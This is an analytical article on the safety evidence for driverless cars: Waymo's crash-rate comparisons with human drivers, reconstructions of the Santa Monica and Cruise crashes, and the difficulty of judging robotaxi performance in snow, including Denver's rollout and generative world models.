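Response times are harder to measure on the road than in a laboratory, where researchers can time a person's response to a light. Danger on the road often develops gradually, so it is unclear when to start timing. For example, if a car waiting in a side road begins to creep forward, its driver may be about to pull out or may only want a better view.

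Waymo measures response time from the moment the evidence becomes surprising. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) treats surprise as a violation of what the driver expected another road user to do. The driver's belief changes as surprising evidence builds up, and the driver responds once enough has accumulated.

Suppose a driver initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a waiting car will pull out. Every tenth of a second, the driver sees movement that is three times as likely if the car is pulling out as if it is not. The odds start at 1 to 99 and triple each time, so the probability passes 50% after half a second. If the probability had started at 10%, perhaps because the other car had already crept forward once, it would have passed 50% after 0.3 seconds. These figures are invented, but they show why one fixed reaction time cannot suit every situation.

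A reference driver model uses this kind of response timing to simulate a competent human driver. Engineers put the model in the same conflict as the automated system and compare how soon each brakes and how fast each is going at impact. Waymo's version simulates a fully attentive driver, which is a demanding standard for reactions because real drivers are often distracted. But the comparison does little to show whether the automated car was going too fast before the conflict began.

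### The Chandler reconstructions

Waymo has also tested its software in reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes that happened between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where it ran its first driverless service. Twenty of the crashes involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues replaced the human drivers with a simulated Waymo.

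Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the Waymo replaced the initiator, the road user whose action created the danger, and avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react to someone else's mistake, and avoided 32 of the crashes (82%).

The initiator result is less impressive than it sounds. Many of the original drivers had sped, run a red light or done something similar. Replacing them with software that obeys the traffic rules has a real benefit because it removes the cause of the crash, but it doesn't require the software to judge anybody else's driving.

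The responder result is more relevant to that question. According to 9to5Google, the Waymo avoided those 32 crashes by driving smoothly, without hard braking or swerving, so its safety margins and speed seem to have mattered more than quick reactions. Lower speed may also have helped by delaying the Waymo's arrival. A car takes almost two seconds longer to travel 300 metres at 40 mph than at 45, and a car crossing its path may have gone by then. The only crashes that the Waymo could neither avoid nor make less severe were those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

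Claims Journal (2021), an insurance publication, reported that Waymo ran these simulations and published the results in its own white paper. The results are therefore not an independent assessment. The study also used only crashes that human drivers had, so it could not count any that only an automated system would cause. For instance, a perfect score in Chandler would not show that the software might drive into floodwater.

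Waymo uses a separate set of collision-avoidance tests, which it also designs and runs, before it lets cars drive without staff. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising, including rare events that could reasonably happen where the cars will drive. The Waymo is always the one responding, so the tests don't measure whether it causes such situations itself.

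Waymo has acknowledged that good reactions cannot prevent every collision. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) reported in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that the company's cars had completely avoided some common kinds of crash, such as leaving the road, but had still been in collisions because of other drivers' actions. They expected such collisions to continue for as long as automated cars share the road with people.

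### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving north at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road in front of it, from behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right side. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

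Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company used its reference driver model to argue that the car did better than a person would have. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes the company's claim that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

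The claim about reaction speed is plausible. If the car and the model driver both slowed at 7 metres per second squared, Waymo's figures imply that the model driver started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. Pedestrians are much less likely to be seriously injured when hit at 6 mph than at 14 mph.

Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) objected that the comparison with a human driver is "not that simple". Waymo's comparison is about how a driver would react, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared. When NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, it noted that the crash happened during school drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

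If the Waymo had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped just before it reached her. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253, enough to stop a car travelling at 15.9 mph. The speed limit where the Waymo hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

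The Suburban hid the girl, so nobody could have predicted her path from her movements. A driver could still have predicted from the school, the time of day and the queue of parents' cars that a child might run out. Koopman and colleagues wanted planners to use this kind of context, and the fourth rule of RSS also requires care where the view is limited. Waymo's model may accurately describe how a person driving at 17 mph would have reacted, but it does not establish that 17 mph was a suitable speed. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

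### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes Exponent's analysis. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-author of the RSS study above, combined its findings into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), which the table draws on.

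| Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan | 15 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The robotaxi sends its first braking command | 19.1 mph |

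The robotaxi accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds that the woman was in its lane, which used up its margin for error. Its software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she was. Koopman argues that accelerating broke a California rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own, not whether the two might hit each other or where the woman might end up if they did. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. When the robotaxi finally braked, it was responding to an unidentified object in the road, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

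Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with the speeds in Exponent's report. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. From 17.6 mph, it could have stopped in about 8 metres, assuming it took half a second to respond and braked hard on a dry road. The conclusion fits a human driver better, since Exponent estimates that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

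Koopman cites another part of Exponent's analysis, which found that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It had barely enough time to do so. At 18.4 mph with 21.5 feet to stop, the brakes had to take full effect within about 0.2 seconds. With a half-second delay, the robotaxi would still have hit her at about 13 mph. If it had been travelling at 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, it could have stopped in time even with that delay.

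The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, because the woman was so close to the front of the robotaxi that its lidars could detect only her raised leg. It was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not recognise this. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph.

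A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. The robotaxi stopped only because the software classified a slipping wheel as a fault in the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the robotaxi was already moving. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known there had been a collision and would not have driven on without checking.

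The human driver caused the first collision and fled. But a self-driving system also has to handle the consequences of other drivers' mistakes, and here the robotaxi made the woman's situation worse after it had stopped. Its manoeuvre was meant to get the car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition, the safe stop that a level 4 system makes when it cannot continue. The manoeuvre depended on the software correctly locating the woman.

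California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Koopman recommends that after any collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff to assess the scene and not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who may be under the car.

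## What crash records show

Individual crashes show how driverless cars fail, but not how often. Researchers measure the frequency by dividing crashes by miles driven, then compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on similar roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a count of incidents without mileage doesn't separate how well a system drives from how much it drives. Waymo publishes detailed mileage and its American competitors do not, so the crash rates below are almost all Waymo's.

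### Two comparisons with human drivers

Waymo updated its own comparison in September 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, released another in July, in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Both comparisons count every crash that involved a driverless Waymo, whoever caused it.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
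| Places | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same, without Atlanta |
| Main measure | Crashes with any injury | Crashes a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human baseline | Passenger vehicles in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | All vehicles in the same urban areas |
| Freeways | Excluded | Excluded |
| Weather and time of day | No separate adjustment | No separate adjustment |
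| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Crash rates for self-driving cars and human drivers are hard to compare, mainly because companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo counts only the more serious crashes and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported ones. The IIHS researchers instead read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which an ordinary car does not have. They judged 159 crashes reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

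That judgement is subjective, but the result does not depend heavily on it. By the researchers' figures, police had some involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be 64% below the human rate.

Chance also has little effect on the overall results. The 95% confidence interval for the IIHS result runs from 60% to 75% lower. Waymo's result is based on about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected at the human rate. Random variation in the count gives an interval of roughly 79% to 85% fewer crashes. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are 3 and 58, a 95% reduction with an interval of about 85% to 99%.

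Neither comparison covers freeways, so neither includes Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes. Even if they did, they would count a car entering a closed lane only if it hit something.

### How much the baseline matters

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in San Francisco was 35% lower than the human rate. Because Waymo had only 25 such crashes, the uncertainty interval is wide, from about 4% to 58% lower. Waymo itself estimates a 90% reduction in injury crashes there.

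Much of the gap comes from different estimates of how often human drivers crash. IIHS puts the human rate at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Adjusting for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, raises the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Location probably explains most of the remaining difference, because the IIHS baseline includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's reflects the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving.

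Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles in the centre of a city and twice per million in its suburbs. If they do a tenth of their driving in the centre, they average 2.4 crashes per million miles. If they did half their driving there, as a robotaxi might, they would average 4. Waymo is right to adjust the human baseline for where its cars drive, but the adjusted baseline depends on a model of how risk varies across the city.

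In Phoenix, where Waymo's service area is less unusual, the two baselines are nearly identical after adjusting for unreported crashes, at about 1.95. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% below the IIHS baseline after the same adjustment. The size of the benefit therefore depends considerably on the choice of baseline, but Waymo's rate is lower than either one.

Empty cars also affect the comparison, since nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect from federal reports on several companies' driverless cars. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. They can't explain Waymo's whole advantage,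 because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

The human rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so they are the right baseline for asking whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard for Waymo to meet, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

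### Which crashes became rarer

Waymo also sorts its crashes by type. The categories come from an earlier company study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The table gives the injury crashes in the latest data. The second column is the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
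|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Single-vehicle crashes nearly disappeared. A car that often misjudged its lane or the road's edge would have many of these crashes, so such errors seldom cause injuries in the conditions where Waymo operates. Single-vehicle crashes would also be the first category to check for problems driving on ice.

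The intersection result is the most relevant to how well the cars judge other drivers, because avoiding these crashes takes more than staying in lane. But much of the reduction must come from the cars obeying red lights and speed limits. The IIHS study found a smaller reduction of 61% for side-on and angled crashes. It also counted less serious crashes and used the broader human baseline.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in the crashes its cars can do the least to prevent. Its cars were in rear-end crashes, and in crashes that followed from someone else's crash, about half as often as human drivers. Among crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

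### Who caused the remaining crashes

The IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes they studied. It was the main contributor in five and may have been in the other five. That works out to about 1.1 crashes per million miles in which the Waymo was not the main contributor, and 0.1 to 0.2 in which it was.

The study does not divide human drivers into initiators and responders, but their rates can be estimated roughly by assuming that each crash has one main contributor, the initiator. Half the drivers in two-vehicle crashes would then be responders, as would about two-thirds of the drivers in larger crashes. Based on the study's figures, human drivers would be responders about 1.8 times per million miles and initiators about 2.2 times.

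By this estimate, Waymo started more than 90% fewer crashes than human drivers did, and was involved in about 40% fewer crashes that someone else started. Accounting only for chance, the second figure could be anywhere from 23% to 56%. These results are consistent with the simulated reconstructions of crashes in Chandler, where the software did best when it replaced the driver who had caused the danger.

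The reduction in responder crashes is direct evidence that these cars handle other people's mistakes at least as well as human drivers do. It doesn't show that they understand those mistakes better, because lower speed, longer gaps and constant attention would help even a car that didn't predict anything unusual.

The companies also write the crash descriptions, which could bias any judgement of who was responsible. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, separate data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car struck the other vehicle. The model agreed in only seven of them. People may read the descriptions more critically, but they have no other account of most of these crashes.

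### Why other drivers run into automated cars

The main evidence that automated cars confuse the drivers around them is rear-end crashes. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, studied test cars in California from 2014 to 2020, nearly all with a person ready to take over. He compared their crashes with those of human drivers in an earlier American project, which put cameras and motion sensors in more than 3,500 volunteers' cars. Both sources include collisions too minor to be reported to the police.

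| Vehicles | Times hit from behind per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human-driven, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human-driven, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |
| Human-driven, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Automated, all companies | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Waymo, Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Cruise, downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |

In the headline comparison, automated cars were hit almost five times as often as human drivers (17.2 against 3.6), but the test cars spent much of their time on busy streets, where human drivers are also hit more often. Waymo's rate was only about a third higher than the rate for human drivers in business areas, and the intervals overlap. Cruise's rate was far higher than any of the human rates, although none of those comes from streets as crowded as downtown San Francisco's.

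Newer data no longer show self-driving cars being rear-ended more often than human-driven ones. Teoh and colleagues found that another vehicle ran into the back of a driverless Waymo 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. That is 40% lower, though the uncertainty interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. These rates are far below Goodall's because they leave out minor bumps, so we can't tell from the two studies how much Waymo's cars improved. Waymo's cars may still get more than their share of minor bumps.

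One explanation of these crashes is that the driver behind wasn't paying attention. If so, an automated car should be hit about as often as any other car in the same traffic but seldom hit anyone itself. The crash data largely fit this explanation. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. In Jang's data on several companies, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

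The other explanation is that automated cars stop when other drivers don't expect it. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study of twelve early crashes, concluded that when the other driver was at fault, it was usually because they had expected the automated car to behave differently. Goodall found that the test cars were more likely to be hit while stopped than while moving. He therefore suspected that the cause was more likely to be where and when they stopped at intersections than sudden braking.

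Later evidence is mixed on whether driverless cars get hit because they stop or brake unexpectedly. In the rear-end crashes Jang studied, 52% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones, so there is no sign that driverless cars stop in odd places more often. These figures don't rule out abrupt braking, though, because a car that brakes too sharply may be hit while it is still slowing down. In side-by-side collisions, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. Some of those stationary driverless cars had probably stopped to avoid the other vehicle, and others may have been blocking its way.

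In the IIHS coding of 53 reportable rear-end crashes involving automated cars from all companies, the automated car struck another vehicle in three but was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, the researchers thought the automated car may have been mainly responsible even though it didn't strike another vehicle. Unexpected stops would fit those cases, but they make up less than a tenth of the total. Inattention or following too closely is the likelier cause of most of the rest.

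### Rain, dusk and darkness

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) is the best-known study of crashes by weather and light. It compared crashes that happened in similar circumstances, using records of 1,099 crashes of cars with automated driving systems, 1,001 of cars with driver assistance and more than 35,000 of human-driven cars. It reported that the odds of a crash for automated driving systems were 5.25 times those for human-driven cars at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning, but 0.335 times in rain.

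These odds ratios do not show how much more or less often automated cars crash than human drivers, although news reports and the study itself present them as if they did. Suppose human drivers and automated cars cover the same distance in each kind of light. The human drivers have 100 crashes in daylight and 5 at dusk, and the automated cars have 20 and 3. The automated cars are safer at dusk, with 40% fewer crashes. But their ratio of dusk to daylight crashes is 3 to 20, three times the human ratio of 5 to 100, so the odds ratio is 3. It is high because the automated cars have an even larger advantage in daylight, with 80% fewer crashes.

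An odds ratio can also reflect when the cars are on the road. A company that keeps its test cars off the road on wet days will have few crashes in rain, however badly the cars drive in it. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that radar may explain the low figure in rain, but their data can't show whether the cars sensed well in rain or were driven less in it.

The dusk result looks fragile as well. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for 3.5% of the crashes of automated and driver-assistance cars together and 4.9% of the crashes of human-driven cars, the opposite of the matched result. The sample also included crashes in which a person was driving the automated car. This was true of 72% of the cars with automated driving systems that rear-ended another vehicle.

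More recent work casts doubt on the turning result for driverless cars. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large, depending on which crashes were counted. This study also compares shares of crashes rather than crash rates, and Jang warns that the two studies are not directly comparable. Waymo's 96% reduction in intersection injuries is stronger evidence because it is based on rates.

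Recent studies still mostly report the share of crashes that happened in each type of weather and light. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) reports that 81% of 1,477 crashes involving automated driving systems happened in clear weather and 62% in daylight. Those figures may mostly reflect when the cars were driven, and the count of Tesla's crashes in poor visibility has the same weakness.

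The IIHS study could not calculate rates by condition either, but its figures make it unlikely that Waymo is worse than human drivers in the dark. Darkness accounted for 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of the human ones, but per million miles driven, day and night, Waymo had 0.52 crashes in the dark and human drivers had 1.09. Waymo's crash rate in the dark would be higher only if the share of its driving done in the dark were less than about half the human share. If human drivers do a fifth of their driving in the dark, for example, Waymo's share would have to be below a tenth, which is unlikely for a taxi service that runs all night.

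The same method is much less informative about rain. Only two of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on a wet road, or 0.04 per million miles of driving in all conditions, compared with 0.20 for human drivers. With so few crashes, Waymo's long-run rate could plausibly be as high as 0.14. At that rate, Waymo would crash more often per mile on wet roads than human drivers if the wet share of its driving was less than about 70% of the human share. A company that takes its cars off the road before storms could easily fall below that.

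### Why snow is still hard to judge

Human drivers do much worse in bad weather. In 2008, Lin Qiu and Wilfrid Nixon pooled earlier research and found that snow raised the crash rate by 84% and the injury rate by 75%. There is no comparable figure for driverless cars. Waymo says that the cities in its data get no appreciable snow, so neither its crash record nor the human baseline includes any. Its Denver service opened after the period covered by the data.

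Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess, because they are rare even among human drivers. If deaths occur at random at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in M miles is exp(−rM). To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher than r, it has to go far enough without a death that this chance falls to 5%:

M = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, M is about 275 million miles. The American rate has been higher in recent years, between 1.1 and 1.4 according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which would reduce M to between about 215 and 270 million miles.

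Waymo's 271 million miles are close to these totals, but those totals apply only if there have been no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human rate also includes people who died through no fault of their own. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

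Any claim about safety in snow has to be based on miles driven in snow. A fleet that does 5% of its driving in snow would have to drive 5.5 billion miles, about 20 times as far as Waymo had driven by June, to collect 275 million miles in snow. A fleet that stopped running in heavy snow would take longer, and its results would apply only to light snow.

Injury crashes would give an answer much sooner. Suppose human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in snow, the same as Waymo's human baseline for all conditions, and a driverless fleet has half as many. After about 3.2 million miles in snow, the fleet would have had about 6 injury crashes, compared with 12 expected at the human rate. That difference is just large enough to show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower. If 5% of its driving were in snow, the fleet would have to drive 64 million miles in all. Finding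 the actual human rate in snow is harder, because police records show how many crashes happened in snow but not how far people drove in it.

Even if Waymo's cars had a lower injury rate than human drivers in snow, their software could still be brittle. If snow raised human drivers' injury rate in Waymo's cities by 75%, it would go from 3.77 to about 6.6 per million miles. Waymo's rate could then rise almost tenfold, from 0.67, before it exceeded the human drivers' rate.

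## Extending the conditions in which the cars can drive

A company cannot measure its cars' crash rate in snow without a driver until it lets them drive that way, so it has to use other evidence to decide whether they are ready. Waymo has been collecting such evidence for more than a decade. Fortune (2017) reported that the company tested modified Lexus cars in snow near Lake Tahoe in 2012, when it was still a project inside Google, and returned with minivans in 2017 to collect data on snow for training its software.

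### From supervised miles to a limited service

Waymo begins with supervised driving, in which a specialist sits at the wheel and can take over. Its main test areas for snow are Michigan's Upper Peninsula, the Sierra Nevada in California and upstate New York. Testing in several areas helps because snow conditions vary. Waymo distinguishes between icy streets, ploughed roads, tyre tracks through a light dusting, falling snow and slush. Recordings from the drives give the networks examples to learn from, and the moments when specialists take over show engineers where the software is weak.

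Engineers also test the cars on closed courses, where they can make a car lose its grip on ice without endangering anybody. There they can measure the friction coefficient of the ice and compare it with the car's own estimate, whereas on a public road they seldom know the true value.

Simulation lets engineers keep testing cars in snowy conditions after the snow has melted. Waymo (2022) described weather simulations that range from the sensor level, where engineers can check whether simulated snow produces the same false lidar points as real snow, to the system level, where they check how the whole car behaves. Waymo has also simulated situations that would be hard to plan a road test for, such as driving on Bourbon Street in New Orleans during the city's rare snowfall in early 2025.

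Hawkins (2025) reports in *Is Waymo ready for winter?* that the fifth generation of Waymo's system can handle cold weather and light snow, and that the company designed the sixth for severe winters. The newer cars have tiny wipers for the roof lidar and stronger heaters for all the sensors. Metzger adds in *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* that Waymo rewrote the radar software to track objects better in rain and snow.

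These changes mostly help the car detect things through snow, and do less to help it tell how slippery the road is. Frances Zhu, who researches autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Metzger that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's work on weather, told Hawkins that the cars can already cope with black ice, and cited freezing weather in Austin the previous winter. Both could be right, since a car can slow down on a freezing night without detecting any ice.

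Waymo's cars also warn each other where they have slipped. A car often discovers how much grip a road has only by braking, and the warnings partly solve this problem by reaching the cars that follow before they need to brake. The first car still gets no warning, and a report from 6 a.m. may be wrong by 9, after the sun has warmed the road or a lorry has gritted it.

The last step is a public service with limits on when the cars run. Waymo says it sets these limits according to local conditions, and Hawkins reports that the company may stop the service when roads are unsafe and most people are staying home.

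### How little snow is in the data

Chen said that snow often makes up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent. By late 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. Even 90,000 miles would have been less than 0.1% of the distance its cars had driven without a human driver by then.

Such a small share is a problem because training reduces the average error over all the examples. If snowy scenes are 0.5% of the examples and the model's error on them doubles, the average rises by only about 0.5%. Engineers can make the program use each snowy scene more often, but this doesn't add new kinds of snow, which is why Waymo is interested in altering and simulating scenes.

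The distance is also too short to show how safe the cars are. Human drivers in the places where Waymo operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.34 per 90,000 miles. A car with the same rate would have a 71% chance of driving 90,000 miles without an injury crash. The supervised miles can reveal faults, but a clean record would be weak evidence that few remain.

### Denver's dry winter

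Denver was supposed to give Waymo's cars much more snow to drive in. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that the city averages about 56 inches a year, compared with less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served. Waymo arrived in September 2025 and had about a dozen cars mapping the city under human supervision. But Denver then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century.

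Waymo replied that its cars had met plenty of snow elsewhere, citing lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, and said that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet (Fish, 2026, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*). This is a good answer for sensing and grip. A snowflake returns laser light the same way in Buffalo as in Denver. But the answer assumes that what the software learns about snow in one city carries over to another, which a winter in Denver would have tested. Local details also matter, such as which streets the city ploughs and where the snow piles up. Zhu told Metzger that automated cars struggle with uneven ploughing and kerbs half hidden by snow.

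Waymo opened in Denver on 1 September 2026, having planned to open early that year. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) reports that dozens of cars would cover 60 square miles and carry riders selected from a list of tens of thousands. All the cars are Ojais, electric vans with the sixth-generation system. TNW noted that Waymo did not say whether the vans would drive in snow.

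By early December 2026, Waymo appeared to have published nothing about driverless trips in Denver's snow, including the miles driven and the hours when it kept the cars off the road. On 14 October, it had opened its San Diego and Tampa services to anyone with the app. Both had started on the same day as Denver's, but the announcement did not mention Denver. Waymo may be waiting to see how the cars do in winter, or it may have too few cars there.

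Even a snowy winter would provide little evidence about injury rates. In June, Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 1,000 miles for each of its 4,000 or so cars. If Denver has 50 cars and snow affects the roads on 30 days, the fleet could cover about 214,000 miles in those conditions each winter. It would need about 15 winters to reach the 3.2 million miles required to show a halved injury rate in the previous section's example. Pooling data from several snowy cities would shorten the wait considerably.

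### May Mobility's winters in Minnesota

May Mobility, which runs automated vans for public transport agencies, has more experience carrying passengers in winter. It has operated in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, since 2022 and started more recently in Eden Prairie, a suburb of Minneapolis. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) reports that the Eden Prairie vans had given nearly 20,000 free rides between 127 fixed stops by mid-December 2025. A human operator rides in each van, and the vans drive themselves about 60% of the time.

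People did all of the driving during a snowstorm on 9 December 2025. They also drive on very cold days, because the sensors are rated only down to 0°F (−18°C). Mark Schmelzle, a May Mobility engineer, said he takes over mostly because the van has trouble determining its exact position. Automated vehicles commonly find their position by matching what their lidar detects with a stored map. Snowbanks, unlike buildings, change shape, so a street can stop matching its map overnight.

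May Mobility is much smaller than Waymo and uses different technology, so its limits don't necessarily apply to Waymo. It also has less reason to rely on its software in a storm when a trained driver is already in the seat. Still, its years of service in a snowy place did not amount to years of automated driving in snow. An operator can truthfully say it runs in Minnesota all winter even if humans drive in the worst weather.

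### How a world model makes a snowstorm

If snow is scarce on the road, a company can try to generate it. A world model is a neural network that predicts what a car's sensors will record next, given what they have just recorded and how the car moves. The network trains on recorded drives, much as a language model trains on text:

1. It compresses each video frame into a shorter list of numbers.
2. It predicts the numbers for the next moment from the previous ones and the car's steering and speed.
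3. The training program compares the prediction with the recording and adjusts the network.
4. A decoder turns the predicted numbers back into images.

Engineers can give the model other inputs too, such as a written description of the weather or boxes showing where the other vehicles should be. To produce a snowstorm, they might prompt the model to add heavy snow to a recording of a clear street. To produce a wrong-way driver, they would put a box in the robotaxi's lane and move it towards the robotaxi, and the model would draw a car there with suitable headlights and shadows.

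The driving software can then drive through the scene. If it steers left, the next images show the street from further left. An ordinary recording cannot change its viewpoint this way. A world model can therefore supply thousands of the recovery examples that imitation learning lacks, and no one gets hurt if the simulated car crashes.

The British company Wayve built an early world model, GAIA-1, in 2023 from about 4,700 hours of driving in London. Its successor, GAIA-2, added recordings from the United States and Germany and gave users direct control over weather, time of day and other vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo introduced its own world model, built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's model generates lidar readings as well as camera images. The company's demonstrations included snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado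 and an elephant in the road.

### What generated scenes cannot supply

A world model trained only on London streets has few examples of deep snow to learn from. Waymo's approach reduces this problem because Genie 3 learned what snow looks like from videos outside the company's own recordings. That information could plausibly teach a detector to recognise a car with a snow-covered roof.

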